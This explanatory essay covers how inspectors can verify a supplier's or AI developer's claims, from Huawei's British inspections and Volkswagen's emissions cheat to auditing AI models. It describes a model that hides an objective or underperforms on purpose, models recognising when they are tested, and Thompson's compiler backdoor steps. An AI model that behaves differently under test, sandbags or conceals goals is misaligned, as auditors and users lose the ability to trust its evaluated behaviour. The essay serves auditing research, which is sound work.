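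Operators also used different versions of the same product, and each version needed its own match. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four operators. A match shows that the inspector has read the right program, but that program may still have flaws.

### Thompson's compiler

An inspector who gets a match still has to trust the compiler, the tool that translates source code into a binary. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained the danger in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler is a program, and programmers usually build each new version of it with the previous one. Thompson used this to hide a backdoor that does not appear in any source code.

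1. He changed the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that he knew.
2. He made a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiled a compiler, it added both changes to the new one.
3. He compiled this altered source code once and installed the resulting binary as the official compiler.
4. He removed both changes from the source code.

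Someone could now read every line of source code for the compiler and the login program and find nothing wrong. But when they compiled them, the installed compiler would put the secret password into the login program and both tricks into the new compiler. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. He credited the idea to an Air Force security review of an older operating system.

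The Banbury inspectors were exposed to this problem because they used build environments that Huawei supplied. If Huawei's compiler had contained Thompson's trick, the binaries built in Banbury and China would both have contained the backdoor, and they would have matched.

Reproducible builds solve part of the problem. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and instructions gets exactly the same binary. If many people build the program on their own machines and compare the results, a hacker who has broken into only one of those machines can't change its binary unnoticed. Volunteers on Debian, a version of Linux, have worked towards reproducible builds for years.

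This would have helped against the attack on SolarWinds, an American software company, which came to light in 2020. Hackers broke into the system that built its network software and swapped in a malicious file during the build. The stored source code looked normal, and up to 18,000 customers received the backdoor in an official update. Independent builds from the stored code would not have matched that update. Thompson's trick could still go undetected, though, if everyone used the same corrupted compiler.

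In 2005, the security researcher David A. Wheeler published a test for hidden additions in a compiler, called diverse double-compiling. The inspector compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler from an unrelated maker, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has no hidden additions, this second result should be identical to the binary that the suspect compiler produces from its own source. A hidden addition would show up as a difference, unless the unrelated compiler contained the same addition. The test requires the compiler's source code and tools that give the same output every time, which some of Huawei's tools didn't do in 2018.

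### Incompetence and intention

In its *Annual Report 2016*, the HCSEC Oversight Board judged that the arrangements had sufficiently mitigated the risks to national security. According to Telecoms Tech News (2019), the 2018 report was the first in which the board could no longer say this. The board offered only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term, and it repeated that verdict in its next two reports.

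Huawei's software had not necessarily become worse. When the number of reported flaws rose again in 2019, the NCSC attributed the rise to the inspectors' growing effectiveness and a few especially badly written components. The 2016 verdict was probably confident partly because the inspectors could see so little at the time. The board also stressed that limited assurance did not mean British networks had become more vulnerable, since operators who know about a defect can plan around it.

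The NCSC added that it did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post that the NCSC had "ruled out" interference as the cause, which is a stronger claim. The NCSC was giving its opinion on the cause of the defects it knew of. It did not say that Huawei's products contained no backdoor, and it could not say how Huawei would respond to an order from the Chinese government the following year.

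The opinion is plausible because so many of the defects would have been useless to a spy. Seventy copies of OpenSSL, for example, mainly make work harder for Huawei's own engineers. But a deliberate flaw is also easy to hide among many careless ones. If somebody planted one of 300 flaws and made it look like a mistake, an inspector who attributed all 300 to incompetence would miss the most important one.

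The function with the misleading name was the closest the inspectors came to evidence of a motive. Somebody seems to have wanted to hide the unsafe code, most likely from Huawei's own checks, although a spy could have written the same line.

As Fortune (2019) described it, the American case against Huawei was that Chinese officials could exploit flaws in its equipment or order the company to spy. The centre's work was very informative about the first risk, showing that the products had serious flaws that various attackers could exploit, whether or not they worked for China. Reading code could not settle the question of spying orders, just as it could not for Kaspersky.

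A buyer doesn't always need to know whether a supplier's security flaws are deliberate. A commentator in the NZ Herald suggested that Britain might have cause to block Huawei for incompetence, whether or not it was spying. If an attacker can use a flaw to shut down a mobile network, customers lose their service even if the flaw was accidental.

### Whether the scheme worked

The NCSC called the discovery of so many faults "an indication of the model working properly", and there is a good case for this. About 40 people found hundreds of flaws that Huawei had missed or ignored, and warned the operators. As far as the NCSC knew in 2020, nobody had exploited the vulnerabilities in Britain. The NCSC also said it could give even limited assurance only because the centre's work had made the defects fairly well understood.

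The scheme succeeded at finding flaws, but the NCSC would presumably have been just as pleased with it if the inspectors had found excellent software, so finding faults can't be the only test. The scheme was slow to check what was running in British networks, taking nine years to verify eight builds, and by 2020 it had done little to change how Huawei wrote software.

Huawei did not dispute the main criticisms. According to Shaikh's *UK Pulls Back on Security Endorsement of Huawei*, the company responded to the 2018 report by saying it was grateful for the feedback and committed to fixing the problems. The board was cautious about such promises because it had seen no improvement from the strongly worded commitments Huawei had made since 2012.

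No similar body published reports on Huawei's main competitors, Ericsson and Nokia, so readers learned that Huawei's software was bad but not whether it was worse than the alternatives. The NCSC could reach its verdict without that comparison because it judged Huawei against good industry practice, but operators needed it to choose between suppliers. Huawei could fairly have complained, since a vendor that accepts inspection can easily look worse than one that has never allowed it.

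### The decision to remove Huawei from 5G

On 28 January 2020 the government decided to let Huawei remain a supplier within limits. It had known for well over a year that the board could give only limited assurance. On 14 July it reversed that decision. Operators could not buy new Huawei equipment for their 5G networks after the end of 2020, and would have to remove all Huawei equipment from those networks by the end of 2027.

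The United States had tightened its sanctions in between. It had restricted Huawei's access to American technology in 2019, but Huawei could still replace many American components with chips of its own design. In May 2020 a new rule barred manufacturers from using American tools to make those chips for Huawei, and nearly all manufacturers used such tools.

The NCSC explained in a published summary why this undermined its arrangements. The centre was part of Huawei UK, which was under the sanctions, so Huawei might be unable to send affected equipment and designs to its own inspectors. Huawei would also have to redesign its products around other companies' processors or develop new chip-making tools. The NCSC cited Huawei's "historical software engineering" as a reason to doubt that it could redesign its products safely. It expected that developing new tools would lead to worse software, and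 it didn't think the centre could hire enough people to examine untested tools as well as products.

The timing suggests that the sanctions caused the decision, because the American rules changed between January and July and the inspectors' published findings did not. The inspection record still affected how the NCSC judged the consequences. If Huawei's engineering had been excellent, the NCSC might have been more willing to accept a redesign, although it would still have worried about supplies and about losing the centre.

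The government went further than the NCSC's published analysis recommended. The NCSC advised against the redesigned 5G equipment but was willing to keep managing the risks of what operators had already installed, and it warned that replacing a large part of the national networks quickly would be "perilous". It also let operators keep buying Huawei's fibre broadband equipment for a short period, because there was only one other major supplier. The government was also under political pressure, as 38 Conservative MPs had voted against it over Huawei in March.

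A spokesman for Huawei UK called the July decision disappointing and said it was about American trade policy, not security. American trade policy did prompt the decision, but the NCSC also had a security reason for it, because it could not vouch for equipment that its inspectors might be unable to examine.

### The centre after 2021

The centre kept operating under the American sanctions because Huawei transferred it on 1 November 2020 to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei still owned indirectly but which was not on the sanctions list. In October 2022 the government issued orders to 35 operators that made the 2027 deadline legally binding.

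The board's June 2021 report appears to be the last one published. Nearly two years later, City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* relayed a Telegraph story that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, had decided to shelve the next one. The centre was still operating in Banbury, and Huawei declined to comment.

The new company filed accounts for 2021 and 2022, according to Companies House's *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*. The business directory CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* still listed it as active in Banbury in 2026, with accounts up to the end of 2024. Outsiders can no longer read the inspectors' findings, though the inspectors probably still have work to do, since operators may keep Huawei equipment in their 5G networks until the end of 2027.

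## What an inspector of an AI system would have to see

Britain's inspectors could count the unsafe functions in Huawei's products because programmers had written each one into the code. But a developer can train an AI model to favour somebody without writing any code that says so. A developer's claim that its model favours no owner, party or country is narrower than a claim to serve humanity, and easier to test. It still matters to the broader claim, because a developer whose model covertly promoted its owner could hardly claim to serve everyone.

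*Is your software on dope?* (2017) defines a program as "doped" if its manufacturer has hidden a function in it that intentionally favours a particular party against the interests of the user or society. To show that an AI model is doped, an inspector has to establish both what the model does and that somebody intended it.

### Why the training code reveals so little

A language model starts with random weights. The training code gives it a passage of text, has it predict the next word, measures how wrong the prediction was, and adjusts the weights to make that prediction slightly better. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good answers, or with a score that is higher when the model answers as they want.

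None of these steps needs to mention a country. If a developer ran the same training code twice, once on a broad mix of newspapers and once on newspapers controlled by one government, it would get two models with quite different leanings. An inspector who read only the code couldn't tell which model was which. In ordinary software, by contrast, a backdoor normally has to be somewhere in the source code, though Thompson's compiler is the famous exception.

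Reading the training code can still prove the claim false. The code might contain a rule that raises the score of answers praising the owner, or a filter that discards articles criticising the owner. The code is also good evidence about the developer's methods, such as whether it trains on users' thumbs-up ratings. But an inspector who finds no such rule or filter has ruled out only the crudest way of biasing a model.

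In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues value source code mainly because it saves auditors time. Auditors who have the developer's code can run their own experiments without rebuilding a set-up that may have taken the developer months to tune.

An inspector should also read the software around the model closely. It adds the system prompt, looks up documents and blocks some answers. People write all of it in the usual way, so an instruction to speak well of the owner would be there in plain words.

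### Data, weights and the developer's records

The training data shows what a model could have learned. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found hateful and child-abuse-related content in widely used datasets that earlier users had overlooked. To check the neutrality claim, an inspector could look for articles written to flatter the owner and compare how the data portrays different parties. A lopsided collection is only weak evidence of a biased model. The web contains far more English than Swahili, though nobody planned it, and a developer may correct such an imbalance later. The examples of good answers used in the last stages of training are a better place to look, because there are far fewer of them and people chose them deliberately.

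Any leaning the model itself has must be somewhere in its weights. An inspector can't read the weights, but she can run the model, watch its internal activity as it answers, calculate which inputs are most likely to make it misbehave, and train a copy further to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show.

Casper and colleagues give an example close to the neutrality claim, in which an auditor worries that a model panders to users' politics. If she can only question the model, she can at most collect answers that look fair. With access to the model's internal activity, she can try to train a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) to detect whether the user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If no classifier can do it, she has much better evidence that the model isn't treating the two groups differently.

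This method is harder to apply to countries. A useful model has to distinguish questions about Russia from questions about France, so the inspector would find that distinction even in a neutral model. She would have to show that the model doesn't use it to slant its answers, and nobody can yet trace a large model's workings thoroughly enough to guarantee that.

An inspector can test a model against a behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. If the developer also keeps a private version with an exception for its owner, its claim that the model is neutral is false. If every version requires neutrality, the inspector can treat a slanted answer as a breach of the developer's own rules, but she still has to find out how often the model breaks them.

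Training records, such as logs and saved copies of the weights from different stages, can show when a leaning appeared. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers traced a different trait through successive stages in the training of Olmo 3, an open model. If a preference for the owner appeared only after one late batch of examples, an inspector would know which batch to read and whom to question about it. But the developer keeps these records, so their completeness depends on the developer.

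Minutes, messages and interviews with staff are the best evidence of intention. Suppose tests show that a model recommends its owner's products more often than rival products of the same quality. The training data might have included a lot of text from the owner's website, or a manager might have asked for the bias. The model could behave identically in both cases, and the messages might be the only way to tell them apart. Evidence of intention can't show that a model is neutral, because a company may sincerely want neutrality and fail to achieve it. Managers can also hide a request by making it in person.

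*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that auditors with restricted access can confirm what a written policy is meant to do, but not whether it works.

### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

An inspector who sees none of this can still test how a system behaves, which is how regulators used to check diesel cars. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) attributes the emissions scandal to the use of a single, precisely defined test. Manufacturers knew exactly what would happen in the laboratory, so their engineers could easily write software that recognised the test and switched off the exhaust cleaning the rest of the time.

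Researchers at West Virginia University took on what seemed to be a standard job of testing diesel cars. They measured what the cars emitted on the road and found that two Volkswagens did not meet the company's claims of low emissions, according to *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (2022). On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of equipping about 499,000 American cars with software that detected official tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Four days after the accusation, Volkswagen disclosed that some eleven million vehicles worldwide had the type of engine in question, according to *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026).

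The explanation from the code came later. According to *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing*, a team led by Kirill Levchenko of the University of California San Diego found the cars' onboard program on Volkswagen's maintenance website and on enthusiasts' forums. The program included the check that recognised an emissions test, under the label "acoustic condition".

Hibbard used the case to argue for open source AI. He thought trade secrecy had let Volkswagen misrepresent what its software did. The case supports him on intention. The road measurements showed that the cars polluted, which might have been bad engineering, but a program that cleans the exhaust only when it recognises a test is very hard to explain as a mistake. Volkswagen had sold affected cars since 2008, and if it had published the source code, somebody might have found the code that recognised tests years earlier.

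But outsiders caught Volkswagen without its source code, by testing the cars in conditions that the software did not treat as a test. Levchenko's team also worked from the program installed in the cars, which every owner already had. Someone reading the source code might still have passed over a check that seemed to be about noise, just as a reader of Huawei's code might have trusted the function with the misleading name. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Transparency in safety-critical systems* wanted reviewers to test programs before seeing any source code, because he thought names and comments would prime them to believe that the code did what it was supposed to do.

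Hibbard's comparison of AI to a car is weakest on how hidden behavior originates. Volkswagen's engineers wrote an explicit condition into the software, which an expert could eventually find and quote. A model could learn equivalent behavior in training, and no one would have labeled it, even misleadingly.

*Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) quotes the US definition of a defeat device, which covers equipment that makes emission controls less effective in conditions a driver may reasonably expect to meet. American regulators can establish that by measurement, without proving intent, and an AI inspector would want the same advantage. A rule against biased models could work the same way, although the public would learn less from it about the developer's sincerity.

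### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen had to program its cars to recognise a test. AI models can learn to do this without anyone intending it, so even an honest developer's test results may be misleading.

Researchers usually measure this ability by showing a model transcripts and asking which come from tests and which from real use. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts. The best scored 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts in which a model acted as an agent, using tools to carry out a task.

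*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The transcripts and questions had changed since 2025, so comparing these scores with the earlier ones is not a good measure of progress. But within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were also better at detecting tests.

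Models also mention tests without prompting. Li and colleagues report, citing Anthropic, that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this rose from 20 to 80 per cent during its training. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of its runs in one set of experiments. These figures probably underestimate how often models notice tests, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

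None of this proves that models behave better when they think someone is testing them. Li and colleagues measured whether a model can tell that it is being tested when asked, and they assumed that it answers honestly. Other researchers altered the internal signals connected with this awareness and found that models' safety-related behaviour changed. They needed access to the inside of the model to do that.

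Rare behaviour is hard to catch even when a model can't tell that it is being tested. A model that slants one answer in a thousand has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through 100 test questions without slanting any, and an inspector would need to ask about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a slanted answer. These figures hold only if the model treats test questions like any others. A model that favoured one country might answer fairly whenever a question looked as if it came from a study of political bias, and asking 3,000 such questions instead of 100 would not help an inspector find the slant.

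In 2025, researchers at OpenAI proposed taking real conversations, deleting the model's last reply and having the new model write it instead. This is the nearest equivalent to measuring a car on the road. It is a sensible idea, but outsiders seldom have many recent conversations to use, whereas the developer has millions. The model may also still recognise that it is being tested. Li and colleagues found that a transcript's original author still affected how test-like it seemed, even after another model had rewritten several of the final messages.

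### The case for letting auditors inside

In 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading companies' models could usually only ask a model questions and read its answers, which is called black-box access. White-box access lets auditors examine and retrain the model itself. Casper and colleagues, writing that year, added the term outside-the-box access for information about how the developer made the model, such as its code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

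They argued that an auditor can ask only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, so black-box tests can prove that a fault exists but can't rule one out. A developer who knows the tests can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Even an honest developer learns little from a failed test about what to repair.

The LessWrong discussion uses quicksort to illustrate the first problem. Quicksort is a common sorting method that is fast on almost every list but extremely slow on a few. Someone who tested it on 1,000 random lists would probably conclude that it was always fast, but a person who understood how it worked could construct a list that made it slow.

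Casper and colleagues also quote Google, which told European lawmakers in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" of verifying an AI system than reading its source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated. Google was largely right about source code, at least for trained models. But it suggested testing inputs and outputs instead, which would conveniently have let it keep much more than source code private.

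*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more value on black-box access than Casper and colleagues do, and treats it as the minimum that any audit needs. It argues that a system's answers are direct evidence of how it behaves, whereas documents about its development may not be. The two positions are compatible, since Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have other access in addition to black-box access.

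Proposals for giving auditors access have improved more than the access itself. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that most outside assessments still relied on public information and public products. They wanted auditors to have access to a model's internals, its training process, and the company's computing allocations, governance records and staff, with more access for audits that had to provide more assurance. They also wanted findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer held, because a change to a model can make an accurate report misleading within days.

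Their audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction. Deliberately training a model to favour its developer doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, although auditors might still catch it while checking the developer's claims.

### Experiments with hidden objectives

Researchers can test inspection methods by giving a model a hidden objective and asking people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from the automated systems that developers use to grade models during training, including by exploiting those systems' supposed flaws, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training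 data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

This is good evidence that access helps, but with only four teams it is hard to say how much. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which made the difference. If it was mainly the data, a developer who publishes only the weights is withholding the more useful of the two.

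Later experiments were less encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, had one group prepare five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. A second group, with access to the models' internals, had to identify which ones did. After 160 hours, it had classified one of the five correctly. It was then allowed to train the models as well, and after up to 80 more hours it had two right, still worse than guessing.

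In the first round, the investigators had also wrongly reported planted behaviour in all three models that had none. An honest developer would have reason to worry about inspectors who make that mistake. Inspectors can also miss some planted behaviour even when they have the model's weights.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would usually deny. Two of the behaviours would directly contradict the neutrality claim. One was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and the other was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

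The investigator could make ten guesses about each model. Using only conversation, it found the hidden behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. The most successful tool used a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue, and raised this to 58 per cent without looking inside the model. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped with some models, but were never the best overall. Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model, with the average across the tools ranging from about 51 per cent on the easiest kind to 22 per cent on the hardest.

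None of the internal tools helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. The investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another when it had the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then checked how the model treated them.

These results weaken the case for white-box access, but less than it might seem. Having a model write the user's lines is technically a black-box method, but ordinary chat services don't let customers do it, so an auditor would still need the developer's cooperation. None of the tools searched the training data, which the successful teams in the 2025 experiment had access to. The investigator was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and in some runs it had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. A better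 model might make more use of the internal evidence.

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours like theirs may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually in normal training. An inspector who found no preference for any country could report that she had searched competently, but on these figures she should not report that the system had no such preference.

### Checking that users get the inspected model

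An inspection is no use to people if the developer gives them a model other than the one inspected. Britain took nine years to achieve binary equivalence for a few of Huawei's products, but comparing two files of weights takes minutes. A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from a file. Changing even one weight will almost certainly change the hash. Inspectors can publish the hash of the weights they examined, and anyone who downloads the model can check that their copy matches.

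People who use a model over the internet see its name but never receive the file containing its weights, and the company can change the weights, the system prompt or the filters without changing the name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, examined a code that OpenAI's service attached to each answer to identify the set-up that had produced it. They sent the same prompt to six model names over two months and collected 69,600 codes. The most stable name, a dated version that should have stayed fixed, returned 37 different codes, and the least stable returned 223. New hardware or software could also change the code, so the weights may not have changed, and an outsider could not tell whether they had.

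Outsiders can instead try to identify a model by the pattern of its answers, known as its fingerprint. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a method that uses eight questions to tell 42 model versions apart with more than 95 per cent accuracy. But small changes to one model are much harder to detect, and a company that recognises the questions can prepare for them, as Volkswagen did for emissions tests. *API-TAIL* (2026) cites work showing that fingerprints can be faked, and other studies that found companies making deceptive claims about which model they were serving.

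Attested hardware offers stronger evidence. It has a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot look into or alter, and it can sign statements about what is running there. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system that works roughly as follows.

1. The developer loads its model into the sealed area and the auditor loads the tests, and neither sees what the other has loaded.
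2. The hardware runs the tests and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the tests to the result.
3. The system publishes this statement in a public log.
4. When a user later asks a question, the hardware checks that the model it is running matches the one in the log, and signs the answer.

The signature would let a user confirm that an answer came from the same model that inspectors had tested for neutrality. It would also have to cover the system prompt, because an instruction to praise the model's owner could make a neutral model biased.

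Even with a small model, the prototype was slow and expensive because it ran on ordinary processors. It produced fewer than two tokens (words or pieces of words) a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Specialised AI chips now have sealed areas of their own, which should remove most of the delay and expense. Nvidia's H100 chip left its memory and the links between chips unprotected, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), but the next generation encrypts both. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that these newer chips processed only 1 to 3 per cent less text with the protection on, or 30 to 40 per cent less with the usual settings. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, and they tested a single machine.

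Users would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a company that controlled the whole attestation system could still cheat. Ristea and Mavroudis add that nobody has yet built the infrastructure to manage the keys at commercial scale.

A mathematical proof could replace trust in the chip. The developer would attach to each answer a proof that certain weights had produced it, without revealing the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that one earlier system needed 388 seconds to prove a single run of a model with seven billion weights. *Sable* (November 2026) reported that its proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as the work they verified. At that rate a developer can't prove every answer from a large model, but it could prove one in a thousand for about 4 to 5 per cent more computing time. Such spot checks would deter cheating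 if the developer had to commit to all its answers before learning which ones it would have to prove.

For the largest models today, hashes are practical, attested hardware looks affordable but lacks some supporting infrastructure, and mathematical proofs are still too slow for routine use.

### Proving what a model learned from

A developer could show inspectors a balanced set of training data and train its model on another. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to detect this. The developer fixes the random choices used in training in advance, so that it can't adjust them afterwards to fit a false account. The inspectors then examine copies of the model's weights saved during training. A model temporarily does unusually well on text it has just seen, so each copy should do best on the data that the developer says the model was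 trained on just before that copy was saved.

An inspector could instead repeat the training and check whether it produces the same weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that this would cost as much as the original training, and that a developer might be able to construct a false training record that leads to the same weights.

Researchers are also working on mathematical proofs of how a model was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested one method on models with up to 13 billion weights. For the largest, it took about 131 seconds to prove the calculations the method covered on a sample of 512 tokens. Leading developers train much larger models on trillions of tokens, so nobody could use this method to prove one of their complete training runs. Even a perfect proof would establish only that the inspector had the right data. She would still have to judge whether the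 data and the resulting model favoured anyone.

### What published weights have revealed

Outsiders have learned a good deal about AI models from published weights. Access to the weights allowed researchers to find, for example, that six open-weight models internally distinguish tests from real use. But outsiders seem to have learned much less about the aims of the companies that publish weights, which suggests that weights alone are not enough to reveal a developer's aims.

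The best-known case that bears on a developer's aims is that of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. On DeepSeek's own website, the chatbot avoided questions about subjects like the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. People who ran the weights on their own computers, without any filter the website might have applied, found that the model itself often refused such questions or repeated the Chinese government's position. The American company Perplexity soon released a version it had retrained to answer them.

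If DeepSeek had claimed that R1 favoured no party or country, these users would have proved it wrong without the company's help. Their evidence came mostly from asking the model questions. The weights mattered because they let people test the model apart from the website and keep testing a copy that DeepSeek could not change.

The weights don't show why the model behaves this way. DeepSeek's managers may have shared the government's views or been obeying Chinese rules that require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Some of the slant may also have come from Chinese training data without anyone at the company choosing it. To find out, an inspector would need the data from the later stages of training and the messages of the people who selected that data, and DeepSeek published neither.

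## Openness to everyone or to chosen inspectors

DeepSeek gave everyone a working model but almost no evidence of why it behaved as it did. A developer that wanted to prove its sincerity would have to publish much more. The main objection to doing so is that people who can read an AI system in full can also run it.

1. To check a developer's claims fully, outsiders need the system itself, including its code and weights.
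2. Anyone who has these can run the system, alter it or build on it.
3. So a developer that proves its claims to everyone also hands the system to everyone.
4. Some of those people will be careless or malicious, and the developer cannot take the system back.
5. At least one of them could do serious harm before anybody stops them.

If every step holds, a group that cared about humanity would keep its work closed, so outsiders could learn very little about its motives from its secrecy.

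The fourth step is the least disputed. Websites can remove a model they host, which puts off many casual users, but people who already have copies keep them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies building on published weights inherit any flaws in them. The developer of a closed model can repair it for every customer at once, but people with downloaded copies can choose not to install a fix.

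### The hastiest group and the four conditions

The opponent of open source in the 2010 thread was thinking of an AI that was almost ready to launch. Publishing its code would let every group that has the code, rather than just one, decide whether the safety measures are good enough, perhaps after changing the AI's goals. The hastiest group would then decide for everybody. This can go badly even if most groups are careful. If 30 groups each have an independent 3 per cent chance of launching too early, the chance that at least one of them does is about 60 per cent.

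A defender of open source replied that shared code would stop a disreputable organisation from gaining a large and lasting lead. The opponent thought this would work only if four conditions all held, and estimated the probability of each.

- No AI suddenly leaps far ahead of the rest (0.4). If one did, the other groups' copies of the earlier code wouldn't help them.
- Somebody makes everyone share, so that no bad organisation can take the public code, add secret improvements and gain an advantage (0.2).
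- Competing AIs keep one another in check at every stage of their development (0.05).
- Nobody can make an AI more powerful by taking less care that its goals stay the same (0.5). Otherwise the least careful developers could have the strongest AIs.

Multiplying these figures gives 0.002, or one chance in 500. That assumes the conditions are independent, which they almost certainly aren't. A sudden leap, a secret improvement or a reckless shortcut could each upset the balance between AIs, so the third condition is most likely to hold when the other three do. If it holds only when they do, the chance of all four is 0.05, or one in 20.

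The opponent gave no evidence for the figures. The second condition has clearly failed since then, because the leading AI companies can read whatever others publish and nobody makes them share their own work. The defender had fully expected some projects to stay secret, and was astonished that the opponent put the chance as low as 80 per cent.

But the defender didn't think the case for openness needed all four conditions. The defender argued that there would be a race whether or not the participants shared code, and that sharing would make an even balance of power more likely. This is a good reply, because the opponent had estimated the chance that openness protects people but not the chance that secrecy does.

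Secrecy, too, works only if several conditions hold. Suppose a secretive group has a 60 per cent chance of being sincere, a 30 per cent chance of finishing first, and a 10 per cent chance of avoiding a disastrous mistake (more than Karnofsky allowed the Singularity Institute in 2012). Multiplying these gives 1.8 per cent. Invented figures like these can't settle which policy is safer, because a list of conditions can easily make either secrecy or openness look hopeless.

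### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Scott Alexander argued against openness in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a few days after OpenAI's launch. He imagines people in 1920 who fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can build from Model T engine parts and send instructions to every household. But anyone who builds the bomb slightly wrong destroys a hemisphere, and within a week both are gone.

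OpenAI's founders had said that many AIs in many hands would restrain the occasional villain. Alexander was more worried about carelessness. In his example, Dr. Good tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, while Dr. Amoral skips the tests to finish first. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and make up for the time spent testing. But if Dr. Good publishes his discoveries, Dr. Amoral can download them and use them without testing, so the most careless person in the world decides when the AI is switched on.

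Alexander thought openness made most sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, since openness would then stop one owner from gaining too much power. In a hard takeoff, where AI improves very quickly, he thought there would be hardly any time between the first useful AI and one that nobody controlled, so giving everyone a copy wouldn't help. Even if such an AI obeyed its owner, he would not publish it, because a villain could use it to overpower a government.

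He took monopoly less seriously. A government can break up a company or regulate it, he argued, and even a world run by Google would be far better than extinction. Hibbard replied that AI is so complicated that regulators could easily end up serving the companies they oversee. He feared most that AI would learn to persuade people subtly in ordinary conversation, as a natural extension of online advertising, and that whoever owned it would come to control society. He thought the public could resist this only if it knew what the AI was for.

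Hibbard also doubted there would be a hard takeoff. He expected the first human-level AI to use most of the computing power its owners could get, and to use it fairly efficiently, which would leave little room for a sudden jump. It would also need to learn from the world, which takes time. A secret project would therefore be large, slow and hard to hide, and governments could find and stop it if the public demanded it.

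This is more convincing for building an AI than for running one. According to *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, models that fit on consumer graphics chips match the best systems within a year. A government that watched the big data centres might catch Dr. Amoral training a model, but it would probably miss him running a downloaded one at home. Hibbard's argument also gives some support to using chosen inspectors, because if only a few institutions can build the most powerful systems, a few teams could inspect them all.

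His stronger objection is to ask how anyone knows that Dr. Good is good. Alexander's argument for secrecy works only if Dr. Good is the one keeping the secret, and it gives outsiders no way to check that. Even the two doctors might not know which of them is good. Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), writes that most groups will probably consider themselves exceptionally altruistic and careful, whether or not they are.

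### Opening some things and not others

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, distinguished several kinds of openness that have different consequences. A developer can be open about its source code, its science, its data, its safety methods, what its systems can do, or its goals and plans.

Bostrom worried most about openness in code and science because it could make the race to develop AI closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be near the front. Suppose the leader needs six months to add and test a safety mechanism once the rest of its AI is finished. If a careless rival is ten months behind, the leader can do the work and still be four months ahead. If the rival is only four months behind, the leader will finish two months behind and may decide not to start. In a close race, a developer can also fall behind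 by using a safeguard that makes its AI less effective. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

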